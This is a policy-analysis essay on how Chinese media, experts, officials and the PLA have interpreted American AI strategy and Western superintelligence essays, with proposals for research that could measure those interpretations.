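On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

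Bessent then made the boldest claim about the meeting in a television interview, which AsiaOne reported under the headline *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In February the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. By Bessent's account, the president had now accepted a similar limit in talks with China. The two positions can be reconciled if the Pentagon objected to a contractor setting the limit rather than to the limit itself, or if "major" leaves room for smaller autonomous attacks.

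Analysts should be careful with this claim because Bessent runs the Treasury and has no authority over weapons, and Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) uses the same general wording. A Pentagon order carrying out the agreement would be much better evidence that it exists.

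Chinese reactions to the chip rule suggest that Beijing doesn't treat even the American government as one actor. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials blame the new restrictions on divisions within the administration and see their relationship with Trump as the best way to limit the damage. After the May summit, People's Daily Online's *ai for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* had also distinguished Trump from other American actors, complaining that American institutions, technology companies and politicians were smearing Chinese AI despite what the two presidents had agreed.

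Blaming the people around Trump lets Beijing object to his policies without insulting him, and Chinese officials may also believe those people are responsible. Either way, Amodei can still be grouped with Washington's China hawks even though he disagrees with Trump.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so chips and tariffs will take up time they could spend on AI safety. If they issued a joint text repeating Bessent's words on autonomous military action, each government could hold the other to that commitment.

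## What Chinese reactions show and what they hide

Chinese policymakers rarely explain in public how they interpret American statements. Outsiders have to infer their views from press coverage, expert commentary and the government's conduct, and all three can mislead.

### How Chinese media covered four essays

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) studied how mainland Chinese media covered four Western texts on superintelligence. Calvin Duff is a British diplomat who did the study during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The texts are Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *AI 2027* by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence.

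Duff analysed 61 primary sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and forum threads. There were more than 20 sources each on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, 13 on *Situational Awareness* and six on *Superintelligence Strategy*. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views.

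In about 52 of the 61 sources (85%), the writer took no position on the text. Some of these writers were still enthusiastic. The day after Amodei published, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, told readers that humanity was about to gain powers beyond imagination and called him "gentle and elegant". A year earlier, Chinese engineers had accused him of picking political sides over DeepSeek.

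Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, almost always in passing, although it is a central theme of all four texts. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Duff gives no figures for the other two texts, but they can be estimated by assuming that each source dealt with only one text. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay then had about 21 sources each, and about 17 of those 42 mentioned competition. About 26 sources mentioned it overall, which leaves about nine of the 19 sources on the other two texts. So perhaps half the Chinese coverage of Aschenbrenner and of Hendrycks and colleagues did not mention the rivalry.

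State-affiliated bodies took little interest. The Paper, a state news outlet, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no state-affiliated coverage of *Situational Awareness*, which makes the boldest claim about destroying a rival's nuclear deterrent.

*Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out, because of the returns Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making. Anyone who thought the essay previewed American policy had a better reason to revisit it in November 2024, when the USCC proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. But with only 13 sources, a handful of articles is enough to look like a wave of coverage.

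Most of these writers treated the essays as forecasts about technology. They passed on the claim that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and prove hard to control, and wrote little about what Washington might do with it. This coverage doesn't fit the view that rivals discount company rhetoric, or the view that they read it as a preview of American plans. Writers who thought Amodei was promoting his company could have said so, as 36Kr did a month later about the company's distillation post. Readers looking for American plans would care most about the passages on military superiority.

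Duff's sample covers media, so it can't show how ministries, intelligence services or the armed forces interpreted the essays. An officer could have read Aschenbrenner in English the week he published. Research by Matt Sheehan, which Duff cites, traces how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring ideas from foreign debates into AI regulation, so some of this coverage may reach officials indirectly. But an official who relied on the coverage could miss the essays' passages about China.

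### The passages that editors removed

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of *The Adolescence of Technology* but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

Editors had treated *AI 2027* the same way in April 2025. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, mostly from the first few days after the scenario appeared. AI Era's article gave a timeline with everything about China removed, and Sina Finance and The Paper republished it. At least one of the few state-affiliated outlets that covered the scenario was therefore reprinting a WeChat post. Several of the nine items say that *AI 2027* is 76 pages long, when it has 71, so their writers probably copied from one another, and the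 nine items probably represent far fewer than nine independent readings.

People discussed the rivalry more openly in less prominent places. A blogger who labelled *AI 2027* science fiction covered the race, the theft of American models and even Taiwan, in a post that had 24 views two weeks later. On Zhihu, many commenters noticed the hostile parts that the sanitised articles left out, and objected to how the scenario portrays China. Some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, which is different from suspecting that it was meant to sell a product or that it described a plan Washington already had.

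The original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the rivalry, so Duff thinks individual contributors and editors made most of the cuts themselves. They may have feared punishment or thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics.

Self-censorship makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of writers who saw the essays as American plans would mention the rivalry if they could write freely, compared with 40% of other writers. An analyst who had thought it 50% likely that a writer saw the essays that way would lower the estimate to about 14% after reading an article that left the rivalry out. If caution reduced the 90% to 45% and left the 40% unchanged, the same omission would lower the estimate only to about 48%. Duff's 43% could likewise come from journalists who see no threat or from journalists who prefer not to write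 about it.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* proposes using censorship as evidence of whether China's leaders see AGI as a security priority. The *AI 2027* website describes a possible coup against the Party, yet people in China could open it in April 2025 without special software. If the leaders came to see AGI as a security priority, one might expect them to block such forecasts, allow less variety in domestic discussion and issue official messages about China's ambitions. But the forecasts might stay accessible even then, because censors concentrate on material that could mobilise crowds, which a long forecast in English is unlikely to do. Officials may also want their own researchers to read it.

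Censors can also delete posts before researchers find them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussion on Chinese platforms spiked after a clip of Xi referring to immortality spread abroad. The authorities then suppressed the discussion, so a researcher who searched later would have found much less than people had written. Duff collected sources on *Situational Awareness* more than a year after its publication, so he may have missed posts that censors had already removed.

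### Propaganda and competition among experts

State media do relay American warnings about the dangers of AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a September Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts an interview from seven months earlier, in which the scientist Zeng Yi told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first in work on superintelligence. Such warnings suit a government that wants a say in global AI rules, whereas an essay about outclassing China militarily might lead readers to ask whether China was falling behind.

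The tone also depends on the audience. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked an American columnist who had predicted a Chinese panic about AI, and assured readers that public debate in China was "more clear-eyed". Earlier that month, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet, though other readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy.

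The head of China's top intelligence agency, Chen Yixin, also reportedly warned in September that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). That danger is domestic, like the one Chinese officials saw in ChatGPT.

Fu Xiaoqiang comes closer to describing a foreign threat. He heads a think tank tied to the intelligence services, and in November he published a front-page article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he accused unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain adversaries by decoupling economies, breaking supply chains and applying their laws abroad. These are government actions, which fits the view that acts count most. The examples also helped him argue for less dependence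 on foreign technology and more central control over security.

Career concerns can shape what foreign-policy experts say in public. Li (2026), in *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals*, describes how Chinese think tanks, scholars and commentators responded within hours of the White House publishing its National Security Strategy on 4 December 2025. To stand out, some argued that an apparent American retreat was really a trap. Others compared the United States to a giant company with Trump as the boss restructuring it, invented new schools of interpretation or had language models write their first drafts.

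Li, who has worked at several Chinese research institutes, explains that experts gain from being quoted in official media, invited to closed seminars and widely read online. Their focus also depends on where they work. Analysts close to the trade and diplomatic bodies look for possible deals, while those in military and security institutions pay more attention to American forces, alliances and technology controls. Li warns foreigners not to mistake the loudest commentary for the Chinese view. His account is an informed impression, and he doesn't count how many articles used each tactic.

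Self-censorship and competition for attention distort the record in opposite directions. A technology editor who cuts the hostile passages from an American essay makes American intentions look milder, while a commentator who needs an audience has a reason to make them look worse. An outside analyst therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that Chinese writers always understate or always exaggerate their fears.

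The experts Li describes rushed to interpret an official strategy, whereas Duff found only one state-backed think tank that discussed any of the four private essays. This gives some support to the view that official documents count most, although the experts also knew that a presidential strategy would bring them more readers.

Some published material could be deliberately false. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that Chinese counterintelligence may use generative AI to produce convincing material that misleads Western analysts. Chinese counterintelligence would gain little from a fake WeChat summary of Amodei, but more from a fake military article that foreigners are likely to translate.

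### What Beijing would have done if it believed the essays

China's actions are harder to fake than its commentary. If Beijing had concluded in 2024 that Washington intended to carry out Aschenbrenner's programme, it would have expected the United States to have superintelligence within a few years and China to lose its nuclear deterrent soon afterwards. It could have launched a crash programme of its own, prepared to sabotage American data centres, strengthened its nuclear forces or pressed for a treaty.

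Most of these responses would be poor evidence. Sabotage plans would be secret, and China was already enlarging its nuclear forces before the essay appeared. Chinese officials have called for international rules on AI, but a country that is behind has reasons to want them whatever it thinks of American intentions. A crash programme would be better evidence, because it would need enormous amounts of chips, money and electricity.

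In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" plan that sets targets for AI adoption and doesn't mention defence. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% of the country by 2027 and 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compares it with the American AI Action Plan of the previous month. The phrase "national security" appears once in the Chinese plan and 24 times in the American one. ChinaTalk cautions that China's armed forces almost certainly have AI plans of their own, and that an economic document is the wrong place to look for them.

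The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 went slightly further, telling the country to "explore" ways of developing AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". Janes reports that the plan does prioritize "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI and unmanned systems. Chinese officers were writing about this kind of warfare long before Aschenbrenner.

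China's spending also looks too small and too scattered for an emergency. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports official estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $570 billion at seven yuan to the dollar) in computing-network investment from 2026 to 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 alone at $650 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the American figure for one year is larger than the Chinese figure for five.

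Some Chinese local governments have also spent badly. *Study Times* complained in November that computing centres had bought chips too weak for the latest AI models, and that companies were using only 71.4% of the country's server racks at the end of June, even though advanced computing power was scarce. Xi had warned in October against blind competition. A leader in a desperate race might also warn against waste, but he would probably gather the good chips in one place too.

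### Disbelief, chip shortages or secrecy

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. It cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET also describes AGI as a goal of both China's national government and its companies. But Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI for other purposes, and The Wire China reports that most influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is imminent.

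Part of the disagreement is about translation. *Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might be just a versatile chatbot. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks the term means AGI in the Five-Year Plan, because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI without expecting it to transform the world soon.

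Qian also warns against judging Chinese ambitions by vocabulary. Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI by having AI write the code for better AI. Chinese researchers more often argue that AGI needs robots that learn from the physical world. Yet the Chinese company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code, without presenting this as a step towards AGI. A search of official speeches for American terms would miss such work.

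Chip shortages could also explain these modest plans. A government that believed Aschenbrenner completely but couldn't get enough chips might still put its money into robots and factory software. Qian suspects that scarcity has also shaped theories about how to reach AGI, since a laboratory short of chips has a reason to prefer a route that depends less on them.

Beijing requires companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that feared imminent American superintelligence and lacked only chips would have bought as many as it could. The rule therefore makes it less likely that Beijing has this fear and is held back only by a chip shortage, though distrust of American suppliers could also explain the rule.

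Secrecy is harder to rule out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the article in The Wire China, has acknowledged elsewhere that he can't see into China's defence sector. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but they look much alike from outside, and a military project could run inside a commercial one.

Even proof that China is racing to develop AI would not show that American essays prompted the race, because a wish for economic growth or an alarming American product could also have led to it.

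### What the armed forces published

The military article that comes closest to the American essays is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Rong and Hu (2025) argue that AGI would strengthen attack so much that striking first could become the best defence, which would create new security dilemmas. They warn against a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI. Hu Xiaofeng, a National Defence University professor who has held the rank of major general, also co-wrote the most cited Chinese article on AlphaGo.

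Rong and Hu don't mention the USCC, Aschenbrenner or any American plan, although they published two months after the commission called for a race to AGI. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a wargaming study from Cornell University. They also doubt that AGI can replace human judgement in war. The article's English translator found no follow-up, and reports that Chinese military writing moved on to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment.

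A larger sample supports the same conclusion. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected to the Chinese military. It found writers concerned with improving "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, by sharing data and connecting different parts of the force. They also often discussed logistics. The articles date from January 2024 to July 2025, according to RAND (2026), so many of the writers could have read *Situational Awareness*.

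Chinese reactions to combat were more direct. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, *PLA Daily* urged the Chinese armed forces to adopt AI faster. The newspaper said that AI had for the first time been part of the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results of strikes. Because this argument rested on what AI had done in battle, a Chinese officer could accept it without having any opinion on whether Washington wants dominance.

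### Evidence that would settle the matter

Internal Chinese assessments would be the best evidence, but researchers are unlikely to see them for decades. A report to the leadership on American intentions might cite Amodei, the USCC or the Pentagon's budget, and would show what its writers recommended in response. These writers also have superiors to please, and Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that leaders may ignore their conclusions.

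Citations in military journals are available now. Researchers could take the 16 publications that Wang and colleagues used, extend the period to the end of 2026, and record every mention of the four essays, the USCC's reports, the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's AI strategy. Counts alone wouldn't be enough, because an officer who cites Aschenbrenner on drone swarms isn't necessarily treating him as speaking for the American state. Two people should independently classify how each writer uses the text.

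| What military writers do | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Cite the essays mainly to point out their authors' commercial interests | Rivals discount company rhetoric |
| Cite the essays as American plans before any official adopts the ideas | Rivals read private proposals as previews |
| Cite strategies, budgets and deployments, and ignore the essays | Official documents and acts count most |
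| Cite the essays only for what AI may be able to do | None of the three |

The dates of the articles would matter as much as their number. If citations of *Situational Awareness* rose only after a government document repeated one of its ideas, the government document probably caused the interest.

Structured interviews could measure how much the speaker's identity affects the way Chinese specialists read a statement. Researchers would show every specialist the same sentence about military superiority, attributed at random to a company head, an advisory commission or the White House, and ask each one to estimate the probability that the American government seeks dominance. Many would give cautious answers to a foreign interviewer, but if the specialists were equally cautious whichever attribution they saw, differences between the three groups would still show the speaker's effect. The researchers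 would have to tell the specialists afterwards that some of the attributions were invented.

Such a study would need many participants. With 40 specialists in each group and answers that typically vary by 20 percentage points, the researchers couldn't reliably detect a gap of less than about 12 or 13 points between two groups. Finding 120 Chinese specialists who would answer frankly, and whose employers would let them, may be harder than designing the questions.

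A cheaper study could measure the effect of censorship. When the next major American essay appears, researchers could save every Chinese post about it that day and check a month later which ones had disappeared. They could also compare mainland translations with Chinese-language versions published in Singapore. If only the mainland versions lacked the passages on the Communist Party, the cuts would be harder to explain by a lack of interest among Chinese-speaking readers.
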